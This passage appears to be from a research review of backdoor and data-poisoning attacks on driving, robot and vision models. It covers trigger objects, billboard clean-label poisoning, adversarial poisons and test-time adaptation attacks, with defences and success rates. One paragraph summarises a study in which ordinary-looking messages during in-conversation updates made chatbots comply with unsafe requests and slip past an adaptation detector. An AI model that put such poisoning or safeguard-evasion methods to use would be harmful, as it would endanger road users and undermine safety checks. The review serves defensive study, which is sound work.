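Someone has to move the arm into the trigger position, and the team imagines a maintenance technician doing so. A technician with hands-on access to the robot could already do harm in other ways. An operator could presumably block the attack by returning the arm to a fixed position before each task.

An attacker who provides the training service can plant a backdoor without poisoned demonstrations. In *BadVLA* (2025), the attacker first trains the part of the model that processes images to respond very differently when a trigger is present, then freezes that part and trains the rest on clean data. The rest never learns to handle the unusual signals that the trigger produces, so the robot moves incorrectly. In simulation, pixel patches, mugs and sticks worked as triggers, with average success rates of 96% to 98%.

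The same experiments included a simpler attack that only added poisoned data. It failed because the robot completed none of its tasks, with or without the trigger, which any routine test would reveal. This result doesn't rule out attacks that only edit data, because the poisoned examples were labelled with random movements, which Guo's team found worked poorly as poison. With one of their models, replacing random movements with reversed ones raised the attack's success rate from between 68% and 76% to around 90% and improved normal performance. A model can learn a consistent wrong action more easily than one that changes each time.

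### Whether a scene could deliver these poisons

The table lists the triggers and what the researchers had to falsify to plant each backdoor.

| Experiment | Trigger tested | What the researchers falsified or controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, false annotation | Two real traffic cones | Images and lane labels |
| Han and colleagues, image scaling | Two real traffic cones | Individual pixels in the image files |
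| Liao and colleagues | Digital mud; digital and real cones | Images and lane labels |
| Zhang and colleagues | Digital shapes | Images and pixel labels |
| Li and colleagues | A real blue cube and a code word | Images, instructions and actions |
| *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | A real blue cup | Demonstrations and the training process |
| Guo and colleagues | A real arm's starting position | Recorded positions and actions |
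| *BadVLA* | A pixel patch, mug or stick in simulation | The training process |

Leaving two traffic cones beside a road for a month would put them in many recordings, but it wouldn't plant Han's backdoor. A person would still mark the lanes correctly, and labelling software probably would too, because ordinary cones don't usually confuse it. A model trained on those recordings would learn that lanes continue normally past a pair of cones.

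A scene could deliver this kind of poison on its own only if the trigger fooled the labeller or appeared beside something that did. An inconspicuous trigger that has no effect on a clean model helps hide a backdoor, but it is poorly suited to delivering one through a scene.

Someone who records robot demonstrations for a company could also poison the data without editing a file, because the operator's actions are the labels. For example, they could put a blue cup on the table and pick it up instead of following the instruction. The attack with two poisoned recordings per task also needed control of the training process, so it doesn't show that such a person would succeed alone. BackdoorVLA used ordinary training, but it needed a larger share of poisoned demonstrations and worked best with a code word in the instruction.

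Another obstacle for an attacker is the amount of poisoned data needed. Ten per cent of CULane's training set is about 8,800 images, and 10% of a fleet dataset of a million clips would be 100,000 clips. Someone on the street could more realistically supply the 20 images that Han used, but those were part of a set of only 3,626. None of these experiments shows whether 20 images would still work among a million, or whether the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples.

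### Further training on clean data

Three of the teams trained a backdoored model further on clean data to see whether the backdoor would disappear. In each case, it became weaker but remained usable:

| Model | Further training | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detector, Liao and colleagues | 50 passes through clean data | 74.2% | 63.7% |
| Segmentation model, cars to road, Zhang and colleagues | 10 passes, using 1% of the clean data | 94.3% | 90.5% |
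| The same segmentation model | 10 passes, using 10% of the clean data | 94.3% | 52.9% |
| Robot model, *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* | 1,000 training steps | 86.4% | 77.4% |
| The same robot model | 5,000 training steps | 86.4% | 73.4% |

The success rate of the robot's backdoor fell by 9 percentage points during the first 1,000 steps but only 4 more during the next 4,000. The robot's success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2%, so it may have become worse at handling objects in general instead of forgetting the backdoor. The segmentation results are more encouraging for a defender, because using more clean data made a large difference.

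*BadVLA* also reports that its backdoor survived fine-tuning and transfer to other tasks. This is plausible because the attacker, after planting the backdoor in the model's image-processing part, freezes that part and trains most of the model on clean data. A customer who fine-tunes the model without changing the image-processing part would be doing much the same thing. Retraining that part on clean data would be a more demanding test.

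Guo and colleagues proposed using the starting-position trigger as a watermark, so that the owner of a robot dataset could check whether someone had trained a model on it. The backdoor was still easy to detect after a little fine-tuning but weakened noticeably as fine-tuning continued.

The training data in these tests no longer contained the poison, but a fleet might keep its poisoned recordings. Even if it did, more training on the mixture of clean and poisoned data wouldn't necessarily strengthen the backdoor. BackdoorVLA's success rate rose at first and then fell during training. Li and colleagues think the clean examples, which far outnumbered the poisoned ones, eventually weakened the association with the trigger.

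### Pruning, filters and altered copies

Pruning removes parts of a network that are relatively inactive on clean data, in the hope that the backdoor depends on them. It usually damaged the model before it removed the backdoor. Liao's team had to remove 400 of the 512 units in a lane detector's last convolutional layer to reduce the attack's success rate from 74% to 16%, and by then accuracy on clean images had fallen from 74% to 21%. In the robot experiments by Guo and colleagues, the success rate stayed above 90% after the team pruned up to 10% of the model.

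Defences that look for poisoned images did little better. Liao and colleagues asked a general vision-language model to find anything unusual in 100 poisoned road scenes, and it flagged only 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud. Both are common on roads, so little in the images was unusual. Comparing each image with its lane labels would be a more promising check for this attack, because the false data is in the labels.

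Zhang's team adapted three methods that look for unusual responses from the model. STRIP found at most 11% of the images with the team's triggers. Beatrix found 55% of the images in which the backdoor turned pavement into road, but no more than 12% for the other new attacks. These methods were originally designed for models that give one label to a whole image. In segmentation, a false label may cover only one car and leave the rest of the output looking normal.

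Some defences failed because they addressed the wrong part of the input. Compressing camera images to 50% quality still left Guo's attack with an 86% success rate, since its trigger is the position of the arm. Li's team used a language model to look for suspicious instructions, which reduced BackdoorVLA's success rate on OpenVLA from 75% to 55%. When they instead added a warning to every instruction, the attack never succeeded, but the robot also failed all of its normal tasks.

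Engineers often enlarge a dataset by adding altered copies of its images, for example with different crops or brightness. Han and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that random cropping or rotation before an image is shrunk could disrupt their image-scaling attack by changing which pixels are kept. Altered copies would be less effective against an attack that uses an object such as a traffic cone, which is still recognisable in a brighter or slightly rotated image. They might also train the model to respond to the cone in more conditions.

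Copying recordings increases the share of poisoned data only if the poisoned recordings are copied more than the clean ones. If five of 500 recordings are poisoned and software adds ten copies of every recording, 55 of 5,500 are poisoned, which is still 1%. But suppose engineers copy only the 50 rare or difficult scenes, and these include all five poisoned recordings. Adding ten copies of each would make 55 of 1,000 recordings poisoned, or 5.5%.

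Synthetic data could preserve a poison in a similar way. A model that generates driving scenes or robot movements also learns from recordings, so it might reproduce a false association in its synthetic examples. Engineers who deleted the poisoned recordings would then have to find those examples as well.

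## Experiments in which the physical scene carries the poison

In 2020, a team at New York University poisoned a simulated car's traffic light classifier by putting up billboards, without editing any images or labels. In the worst case, the classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 34%. Other researchers have added correctly labelled photographs of a trigger object to the training data of face and animal classifiers, but this usually produced no backdoor. The results differ mainly because the extra cue was much more useful to the traffic light classifier.

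### Billboards that follow the traffic lights

In *Bait and Switch*, Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020) considered a car that has learned to read traffic lights in one town and needs retraining for another. The attacker rents or installs electronic billboards beside some of the second town's lights. While the car collects training data, each billboard shows a dog when the light is green, a cat when it is red and a fish when it is yellow. An honest person labels every image with the light's real colour. Once the retrained car is in service, the attacker swaps the pictures.

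The team tested this in the CARLA simulator with ResNet18, a small image network adapted to classify the three colours. It was 99.57% accurate in the first town, which had 24 traffic lights, but only 65.51% accurate in the second, which had 37. Retraining on billboard-free images of the second town raised this to 98.25%, even though the test images included billboards. The billboards therefore didn't mislead an unpoisoned classifier, so they weren't an evasion attack, and any later drop in accuracy had to come from the training data.

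The team then retrained the classifier with billboards beside some of the lights and tested it with the pictures swapped:

| Lights with billboards during retraining | Accuracy at the same lights | Accuracy with billboards at other locations | Accuracy with billboards moved by a few metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 | 69% | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 64% | 73% | 72% |
| 18 | 62% | 63% | 60% |
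| 37 | 33.89% | (no other lights) | 35% |

Placing billboards beside three lights, only 8% of the town's total, lowered the classifier's accuracy at those lights by 21 percentage points. The error also spread to lights that had no billboard during retraining. Patel and colleagues describe the middle column as a test at new locations but label it in their plot as accuracy at all locations, so the averages may include some of the poisoned lights. With only three poisoned lights, though, the other 34 would dominate the average.

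Engineers often retrain only the last layers of a network, which leaves less room for new associations. With 18 poisoned lights, retraining only about a fifth of the weights weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Accuracy at those lights was 73.7%, compared with 62.4% when the team retrained all the weights. Other billboard images worked about as well, reducing accuracy to 64% with the same number of lights.

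The score of 33.89% is about what random guessing among three colours would achieve. A classifier that relied entirely on the billboards would have scored 0%, because every swapped picture pointed to a wrong colour. So the network probably still used the lights to some extent, even with a billboard beside every one.

The paper reports overall accuracy, from which readers can't tell how often the classifier mistook red for green. The team describes swapping the pictures in the test data so that red lights had the picture previously paired with yellow, and green lights had the one previously paired with red. The cue therefore pushed the car toward stopping at green lights more than toward running red ones. An attacker could presumably have chosen a more dangerous swap.

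### Why correct labels gave no protection

When a red light and a cat always appear together, a network can lower its loss by relying on either one, and the label "red" is correct whichever it uses.

In an invented example of how the two cues combine, the colour of a distant traffic light adds 2 to the logit of the right class, and a billboard adds 3 to the logit of whichever class its picture accompanied in training. All other contributions are zero.

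| Image | Logit of the right colour | Logit of the billboard's colour | Probability of the right colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with billboard | 2 + 3 = 5 | The same class | 98.7% |
| Light without a billboard | 2 | No billboard | 79% |
| After the swap | 2 | 3 | 26% |

During training, the network appears to read the light almost perfectly. After the swap, it gives the wrong colour a probability of 71%.

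Training on recordings of traffic lights without billboards makes the network rely more on the light itself. But these recordings don't directly contradict what the network learned from the billboard, because none of them shows a cat beside a green light. This may explain why three poisoned lights had such a large effect even though the other 34 were clean. Adding a few recordings of a cat beside a green light would help more than adding more ordinary ones.

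A fleet that kept recording after the swap would collect those examples. If people labelled them correctly and engineers retrained the model on them, the billboards would become poor evidence and the attack should weaken. The swap helps the attacker most before the next update.

Checking labels would not have exposed the attack, because all the labels were correct. An engineer would have had to notice that the billboard pictures changed with the lights, or test the classifier on images where they didn't. An ordinary test set from the same streets during the same weeks would contain the same matching billboards, so the poisoned classifier would score highly on it.

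### What a simulated town leaves out

Each colour of the traffic light always appeared with its own billboard picture. Few ordinary street objects indicate a light's colour so reliably. An attacker could synchronise a screen with a traffic light, but a sticker or a parked van can't change when the light does. Fixed objects are better cues for things that don't change, such as a sign's type.

The experiment also used labels from the simulator instead of a human labeller. Each label recorded the true state of the nearest light. This is the right way to test whether the attack works with correct labels, but real labelling errors could strengthen or disrupt it.

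Patel and colleagues appear to have given the classifier the whole camera image, taken from up to 35 metres from the traffic light. At that distance the light is small, while a billboard can be large and bright. Many driving systems first find the traffic light and then classify a close crop of it, which might exclude the billboard. Today's end-to-end models map the whole scene to a path without this crop, so the older classifier may resemble them in this respect.

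The dataset was tiny by current standards. It had 12,400 images of each colour in the second town, or 37,200 in total, which is about ten minutes of continuous video at the simulated car's rate of 60 images a second. If the images were evenly divided among the lights, three lights supplied about 3,000 of them. A company that retrains on recordings from hundreds of cities would have many more examples of lights without billboards, and its model would probably classify them accurately before it encountered the attack.

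### Correctly labelled photographs that planted no backdoor

Researchers who study clean-label backdoors with physical triggers have tested a simpler version of the same idea, which they call the "naive" attack. The attacker adds photographs of the target person wearing an accessory such as sunglasses, correctly labeled with that person's name. If the network learns to treat the sunglasses as evidence for that name, it should then misidentify someone else who wears them.

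This almost never happened. In *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2026), Dao, Doan and Wong report average success rates of 0.0% or 0.1% for the naive attack in all eight settings. The settings combined four triggers, two for faces and two for animals, with retraining of either the whole network or only its final classifier. For each trigger, they randomly chose one pair of classes, the class to be misidentified and the target class the attacker wanted it mistaken for. Another pair might give a different result, for instance if the target person already wore glasses in many of the clean photographs.

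Only the face tests used real photographs for the naive attack. The team had no pictures of koalas with tennis balls or red pandas with phones, so they pasted the objects into existing animal photographs. If the attack failed in the animal tests, the difference between pasted and real objects could be part of the reason.

In the same study, when Dao and colleagues used real photographs of the trigger with false labels, the attack succeeded in 99.3% to 100% of face tests and 56.4% to 89.9% of animal tests. The poisoned images made up less than 0.3% of the training data, about 30 photographs per trigger. With correct labels, that number of photographs was not enough to plant a backdoor.

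Their own attack keeps the correct labels and succeeds far more often than the naive one in most settings. It changes the pixels of target-class images so that training on them has a similar effect to training on mislabelled photographs of the trigger object. The altered images don't contain that object. Someone who can only rearrange a scene has no obvious way to make such precise changes to pixels.

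### Why the billboards worked and the sunglasses didn't

In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) argue, much as Turner and colleagues did, that triggers on correctly labelled images are weak because the network tends to learn the ordinary features of the class instead. In the *NARCISSUS* tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the simple attack was ineffective unless about 70% of the target class carried the trigger.

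But the share of poisoned images can't fully explain the different results. In the Dao and colleagues study, poisoning about 10% of the target class had no effect, while billboards beside 8% of the traffic lights caused a large drop in accuracy. The two classifiers were also very different to begin with. The face network had already trained on a large collection of faces, and it reached over 99% accuracy on the new people. The traffic light network was wrong about a third of the time when its retraining began.

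Training pushes the network towards a new cue more strongly when the network gives the right answer a lower probability. The gradient on the right answer's logit, *q* − *t*, is −0.01 for an image where that probability is already 0.99. For an image where it is 0.40, the gradient is −0.60, which is 60 times as large. The network could therefore learn to use a billboard in the second image, but it would learn almost nothing from sunglasses in the first.

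The cues also differed in how easily the network could use them. A face fills most of a portrait and provides many features, whereas a traffic light may cover only a few pixels beside a much larger billboard. Every colour had its own billboard picture, so the network could use the pictures to separate all three classes. The sunglasses were evidence for only one of 100 people, and some celebrities in the dataset may have worn sunglasses in their ordinary photographs, which would have contradicted the cue.

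Finally, the experiments measured success differently. In Patel and colleagues' experiment, any wrong colour reduced accuracy, whereas the face attack succeeded only if the network chose one particular person out of 100. The sunglasses could have had a weak effect that went unnoticed because it didn't change the network's final answer. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

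An altered stop sign that fools the current model seems closer to the billboards, because the model still has something to learn from it, though making an image hard to recognise doesn't guarantee success. Dao and colleagues also tested the method of Turner and colleagues, which makes images harder to recognise before adding the trigger. Its average success rate was at most 12.6% in any setting, and usually below 2%. That version used a digital picture of the trigger in training and a real object afterwards, so a sticker that a car films both times might do better.

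Zeng and colleagues designed a trigger to resemble features that a network already associates with the attacker's chosen class. By altering 0.05% of the training images in the Tiny-ImageNet dataset, they caused the network to assign 85.81% of test images with the trigger to that class. They also activated such a backdoor by applying the trigger to physical objects. They still edited the training images digitally, but the result suggests that a trigger works better if it resembles features the network has already learned.

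### Real objects with false labels

Photographs of real objects can add a trigger to a dataset without digital editing, but most studies of this kind also falsify the labels. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) photographed ten volunteers with seven objects, including sunglasses, a bandana, stickers and earrings. They labelled the trigger photographs with another person's name and used them to train face-recognition networks.

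When a quarter of the training images were poisoned, attacks using six of the objects succeeded 81% to 100% of the time, depending on the object and the network. Earrings succeeded only 58% to 85% of the time and made the networks noticeably worse at recognising people without them. The networks relied mainly on the centre of the face, so they gave little weight to an object at its edge. Moving the bandana off the face reduced its success rate from 98% to 72%. On a street, an object beside a sign might have less effect than one on it, although the billboards show that a network can learn to use the surroundings.

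A dataset may already contain objects that an attacker could use as triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public image collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear alongside many others. They built a network linking kinds of objects that appeared in the same photographs. Objects with many links, such as jeans, chairs, wheels and chain-link fences, were good candidates for triggers.

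The team then gave false labels to photographs that contained a chosen object, the trigger. In tests on Open Images with 20% of the training data poisoned, the trigger produced the chosen wrong answer 68% of the time on average. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 72%. One filter found about 65% of the poisoned photographs, but removing everything it flagged and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4% on average.

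The objects in these "natural" backdoors already occur in the data, but false labels create their association with the target class. With correct labels, a chain-link fence would appear with tigers, cougars, pickup trucks and baseball players, so it would be poor evidence for any one of them. The attack needs an object that appears with many classes like this, but a spurious cue with correct labels works best if it appears with only one. A search for accidental poison in a fleet's data would therefore have to look for objects that appear with a single class, such as an advertisement that appears only beside one type of sign.

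### Recent work on robots and vehicles

No one seems to have published a replication or extension of the billboard experiment on a current driving or robot model in 2025 or 2026, although a study under a different name would be easy to miss. The closest recent papers assume attackers who can alter or supply data files.

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) studies a world model that a developer periodically retrains on recordings from a deployed robot, much like a fleet learning loop. The attacker has write access to the recordings, perhaps through a compromised logging system, and replaces what the robot observed after an action with a false outcome, leaving the starting observation, action and reward unchanged. A person in the room might create a misleading outcome without altering the file, for example by fixing a cup to the table so that it doesn't move when the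 robot pushes it. The recording would be accurate but unrepresentative. The paper doesn't establish whether enough such recordings could corrupt the model, because its attacker calculates the false outcomes, usually with full knowledge of the model.

In *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (2026), a dishonest supplier of robot demonstrations subtly alters its own data. The demonstrations look safe and would produce a safe robot if the customer trained on them directly. The harm appears when the customer instead uses them with a world model to generate synthetic training data. The supplier has much more control than a passer-by and must be able to compute how changes to the data affect the world model.

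*Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) keeps the original class labels, as the billboard attack did, but its attacker inserts poisoned samples directly into a vehicle dataset, at rates of up to 40%. Software that creates additional examples from the dataset can then multiply the poisoned samples. *Your Robot Was Trained on a Lie* (2026) corrupts the collision meshes, the digital shapes that determine how objects touch in a robot simulator, and leaves the samples and labels unchanged. A robot can then learn from accurate recordings of a simulation with false physics, but the attacker has changed a file instead of a real object.

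## Experiments on how recorded attacks are labelled

Fowl and colleagues found that training on attack images damaged classifiers badly when the images had correct labels, and much less when they had the wrong labels assigned by the fooled network. Differences in when the attacker computed the alterations and how much of the data they cover explain most of the apparent conflict with adversarial training, which depends on correct labels.

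### Correct labels and the fooled network's labels

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Fowl's team changed each image just enough for a fixed network to misread it, by at most 8 of the 255 brightness levels in any pixel. They then trained new networks from scratch:

| Training images | Labels | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | Correct | 94.56% |
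| With random noise | Correct | 90.52% |
| Attacked | Correct | 6.25% |
| Attacked | The fooled network's | 78.98% |

Random guessing would score 10%. Since random noise of the same size did little harm, the damage must come from the specific changes the attack makes to the image. An attack that makes a network classify a dog as a cat adds faint features that the network associates with cats. If the label remains "dog", a new network trained on the image learns to associate those features with dogs, and it then classifies ordinary cats as dogs. When the team pushed every image of one class towards the same wrong class, the new networks confused exactly those pairs of classes.

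If the image is labelled "cat", the label matches the added features, so the image is useful for training. One network trained without any pictures of cats learned to recognise ordinary cats from images that an earlier network had mistaken for cats.

The 78.98% accuracy was measured only on ordinary images, so it doesn't show that wrong labels are harmless. The new network had also learned to give the attacked images their wrong labels. A car model trained this way would presumably still misread the altered sign.

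The damage almost vanished when some of the training images were clean:

| Share of images left unaltered | Accuracy after training on these alone | Accuracy after adding the attacked images, correctly labelled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

In each row, the network did about as well as it would have if the attacked images had been discarded. Results were similar on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs.

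However, average accuracy over all classes can hide serious damage to one of them. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues altered all the training photographs of 50 people and none of those of 10,525 others. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%, although the altered photographs were a small part of the dataset. The equivalent for a fleet would be a rare type of sign that appears in the data mostly in altered form. Someone with stickers could hardly alter most stop signs, but might alter most signs of a type found at only a few junctions.

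### Why adversarial training has the opposite effect

Fowl's team never updated their alterations, so the new network could rely on the added features throughout its training. Adversarial training updates the alterations as the network learns. If the network starts to treat cat features as evidence for "dog", the next alteration exploits this and raises the loss, so the network has to learn features that are harder to disturb.

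Adversarial training, which makes fresh alterations to images during training, can even cancel the effect of the fixed alterations in poisoned images. When Fowl and colleagues ran it on their poisoned images, accuracy on ordinary images recovered to 83.01%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, repeated the test with another network and reached 85.11%, about the same as adversarial training on clean data. However, on ImageNet, adversarial training can lower a network's accuracy on ordinary images from 76.13% to 47.91%, which a driving company could hardly accept.

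The choice of network also affects the result. Alterations computed against an adversarially trained network made weak poisons, and a new network trained on them still reached 81.79%. Hapuarachchi and Xiong also poisoned a network pretrained on other images, and it still scored 76.56% on ordinary pictures. This network was larger than the one that fell to 6.25%, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference. Still, a company that updates an existing driving model is probably less vulnerable to this poisoning than one that trains a model from scratch.

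Attackers can also design poisons that still work against adversarial training. In *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) computed their alterations with an adversarially trained network and pushed all images of a class towards the same wrong class. They allowed changes four times as large as those in the main CIFAR-10 experiment. Adversarial training on the poisoned data gave 56.52% accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 85.14% when the training data was clean. Accuracy on newly attacked images fell from 51.71% to 0.57%.

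A still simpler poison changes one pixel in the same way in every image of a class. In tests by Hapuarachchi and Xiong, a network adversarially trained on such images scored only 12.20%. Their adversarial training used very small changes spread over the whole image, whereas this poison makes a large change in one place. A sticker is also a large local change, so the usual form of adversarial training may not stop a model from learning it as a spurious cue.

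*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes an attack on driving models that combine several camera views, and recommends using the attack's patterns for adversarial training. Recordings of such patterns would be fixed examples, though, so they would protect a model less than newly generated ones.

### Correctly labelled failures from a driving simulator

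Some evidence from driving suggests that a small number of correctly labelled failures can help. *survAIval* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2023) describes a simulator with two sets of steering wheels and pedals for the same virtual car. One person drove seeing only the output of a segmentation network, while another saw the normal picture and took over when a collision seemed likely.

The team had stopped the network's training early so that it would make mistakes. The second driver had to intervene every 3.34 km on average, and the simulator saved the three seconds before each intervention. Fifty such failures involving pedestrians, recorded at ten frames a second, supplied 1,500 frames. The CARLA simulator generates the scene, so it can label every pixel correctly regardless of what the network predicted.

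The researchers replaced ordinary frames in the training set with an equal number of these frames and fully trained a network on the result. The average distance between dangerous failures rose from 7.73 km to 13.84 km. Another network, trained on data with just as many pedestrian pixels but no recorded failures, averaged only 7.52 km, so the benefit didn't come simply from having more pedestrians in the data.

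These averages are based on few failures. The original network failed 13 times in 121 km and the improved one 11 times in 153 km. Dividing total distance by failures gives 9.3 km and 13.9 km per failure, a smaller improvement than the published averages suggest, and chance could explain much of it. The failures also came from an under-trained network, with no attacker involved. The selection method still carries over to a fleet. A human intervention marked each clip as a mistake, and the label came from something other than the model that made the mistake.

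### Labels that spread through unlabelled data

Automatic labelling removes that independence if the model being trained also supplies the labels. In the methods that Carlini attacked, the network trains on its own predicted labels for most of the images. On CIFAR-10, people labelled as few as 40 images.

An isolated poisoned image usually fails because a network tends to label similar images the same way, and most of the images similar to an odd picture of a stop sign are ordinary stop signs. Carlini changes which images are similar to the chosen picture by adding a graded series of blended images. In one training run, the network had learned the first image in the series after ten passes through the data, and it began to give the last image the wrong label at about the 80th pass.

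When the series made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 images in CIFAR-10, the network gave the chosen picture the attacker's label in 67% of trials. At 0.5%, the rate was 91%. These averages cover several datasets and training methods, with only eight trials for each combination. The more accurate training methods were easier to attack, perhaps because they learn more from unlabelled images. Increasing the number of human labels from 40 to 4,000 cut successful attacks on one method from five in eight to one in eight, but attacks on another method succeeded seven times in eight with either number of labels.

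The attacker in those trials knew at least one labelled training image. Without that knowledge, about half of the attacks succeeded, and only when 1% of the data was poisoned. The attack was easier when the attacker knew the weights from which training started, and it then worked in eight of ten trials with 0.1% of the data poisoned. A company that fine-tunes its last release could be exposed to this attack if someone had extracted that release's weights from a car.

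A car's video contains graded series because an approaching sign changes only slightly from frame to frame, so labels could spread along these frames too. If the labeller identifies the sign correctly from close up, that label would help correct its errors at a distance, but a confident error from close up could spread to the earlier frames. Unlike Carlini's series, which connects two different objects, these frames show the same sign, and an error wouldn't necessarily affect other signs.

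His best defence tracks how the network's predictions change during training. Many other images influence an ordinary image, while the images in a poisoned series mainly influence one another. If the prediction for one image changes and the prediction for another changes in the same way one pass later, the first image may have influenced the second. The defence calculates this influence for every unlabelled image and removes those that depend heavily on a few close neighbours.

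The defence separated poisoned from clean images perfectly in every task where the attack had worked. When the attack had failed, it found all the poisoned images but also flagged 0.1% of the clean ones. Engineers have to train the network a second time without the flagged images, which doubles the training time. Carlini expects future attacks to get around the defence.

Fleet data would cause a more immediate problem because consecutive video frames are almost all near-duplicates, and the clean images that came closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another. Engineers would probably have to treat a whole clip as one example. The defence also depends on a label spreading gradually, so it might miss an altered sign that a separate labelling model misreads from the start.

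### Models that update themselves during use

Some models adjust their weights or internal settings to the data they receive in use, a technique called test-time adaptation. It helps when conditions change, for example when a vision model trained on clear-weather images is used in fog. If a car's model adapted this way, it could misread an altered sign and immediately train on its own wrong reading. The same input would be both an evasion attack and a poison, with no upload or labeller in between. In the fleet learning loop described earlier, weights change only with a new release, so this danger applies only to vehicles or robots that also adapt during use.

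In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) showed that malicious images can make a network misread a different image that nobody has altered. Many networks process images in batches and rescale each internal signal *z* using the batch's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

rescaled signal = (*z* − *μ*) ÷ *σ*

Suppose a clean image gives a signal of 4, and the signals in its batch have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so its rescaled signal is 2. If an attacker replaces a fifth of the other images with ones that give a signal of 12, the mean rises to about 4 and the clean image's rescaled signal falls to about 0.

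Ten malicious images in a batch of 200 made the network give an untouched image the attacker's chosen label in 92.8% to 99.5% of trials, depending on the adaptation method. These batches came from ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with blur, noise and simulated weather. On the smaller CIFAR-10-C images, the same share of malicious images succeeded only about a quarter of the time, and the attacker needed 40 malicious images to exceed 80%. Mixing in the mean and standard deviation from the original training made the attack less successful, but adding more malicious images could overcome this defence.

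The attacker in these tests knew the network's weights and could read every other image in the batch. The main version of the attack worked mostly through the mean and standard deviation, which the network recalculates for each batch, so its effect should largely end with that batch. A poison that changes the weights can also affect later batches.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, tested attackers who knew only the original weights and couldn't see other users' images. Across seven adaptation methods on CIFAR-10-C, the average error was about 18% without an attack and no more than 24.25% under the earlier attacks. The team's own attacks raised it to 36% or 37%. A network that didn't adapt had an error of about 44%, so on average adaptation was still worthwhile under attack.

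Individual methods varied widely around the average. One simple method's error rose from 19.29% to 74.93%, while the error of a method that averages its weights over time never exceeded 20.12%. Ignoring uncertain predictions and occasionally restoring some of the original weights also seemed to help. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which studies devices that each adapt their own copy of a shared model, cites earlier findings that a few poisoned inputs can do substantial damage. The results of Su and colleagues suggest that the damage depends heavily on the adaptation method and on what the attacker knows.

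*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a newer attack that adds a trigger. The attacker submits altered images that make a clean network respond to a chosen pattern as if it had a backdoor. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time, while predictions for other images stayed close to normal. The trigger could be a physical patch, but the attacker must also get precisely computed images into the same batch, which would be much harder for a passer-by than supplying the patch.

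The newest work, *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026), attacks language-model chatbots that update a small add-on to their weights during a conversation. A series of ordinary-looking messages made the models more likely to comply with unsafe requests than the same messages did with updates switched off. A filter that screened incoming messages flagged every attack before its final request, whereas a detector designed to spot unsafe adaptation missed every successful attack on one of the models. These results give some reason to check data before a model learns from it, though a text filter's success is weak evidence that filters for road scenes would work.

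Slower forms of updating carry a similar risk if the developer doesn't keep old data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies models that learn a sequence of tasks without storing examples from earlier ones. Poisoning one task did more harm than when the model trained on all the tasks together, and it also reduced accuracy on earlier and later tasks. Mixing new fleet recordings with a large archive gives some protection, because each round of training still includes clean examples.

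### When the car and the labeller make the same mistake

A separate labelling model helps only if it correctly labels the clips that the car misread. Suppose a labeller misreads 1% of ordinary signs. If its errors were independent of the car's, it would mislabel about 10 of 1,000 clips that had fooled the car. If the attack also fooled the labeller half the time, it would mislabel about 500. In both cases, the labeller would score 99% on an accuracy test of ordinary signs.

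There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 that runs an automatic labeller for driving data on scenes altered to fool a car. The nearest substitutes are studies of whether attacks on one detector also fool others. But an offline labeller has advantages over a detector in a moving car, because it can use the whole recording, including what happened later, and may have data from several sensors.

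Labelling recordings in hindsight works well against attacks that make a detector report objects that don't exist. If the car drove straight through the place where its detector had reported a pedestrian, the labeller can conclude that nobody was there. The labeller can also use a clear view of a sign from nearby to correct a misreading from further away.

Combining frames doesn't always help, however, because a majority vote makes a strong attack more likely to succeed, even though it makes a weak one less likely to. If a labeller misreads each of five frames independently with a probability of 30%, the vote is wrong 16% of the time, but if the probability is 70%, the vote is wrong 84% of the time.

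A second sensor can correct errors about shape and position. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) describes patterns that resemble a road surface but make camera-based detectors report objects that aren't there. As with a projected pedestrian, a laser scanner should measure only flat road there, so a labeller could reject the false object. But a scanner would help little with a sticker that changes how a camera reads a sign, because the sign is real and its shape hasn't changed.

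An older recording of the same junction would be more useful in that case. If dozens of cars read the sign as "stop" last month and it now appears to be a speed limit sign, a labeller could send the clip to a person. Cities replace signs, so the person would still have to look at the picture.

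## What operators disclose about training on field data, and the record of incidents

Waymo has publicly outlined how it trains new driving models on recordings from its own cars, including its use of automatic labellers. Tesla has published rules for what its customers' cars may upload, but much less about what happens to the recordings afterwards. Robot developers describe their labels in more detail. None of these disclosures includes the error rates that would show how often an altered scene becomes harmful training data. A limited search found no documented case of this.

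### Waymo's Critic and automatic labellers

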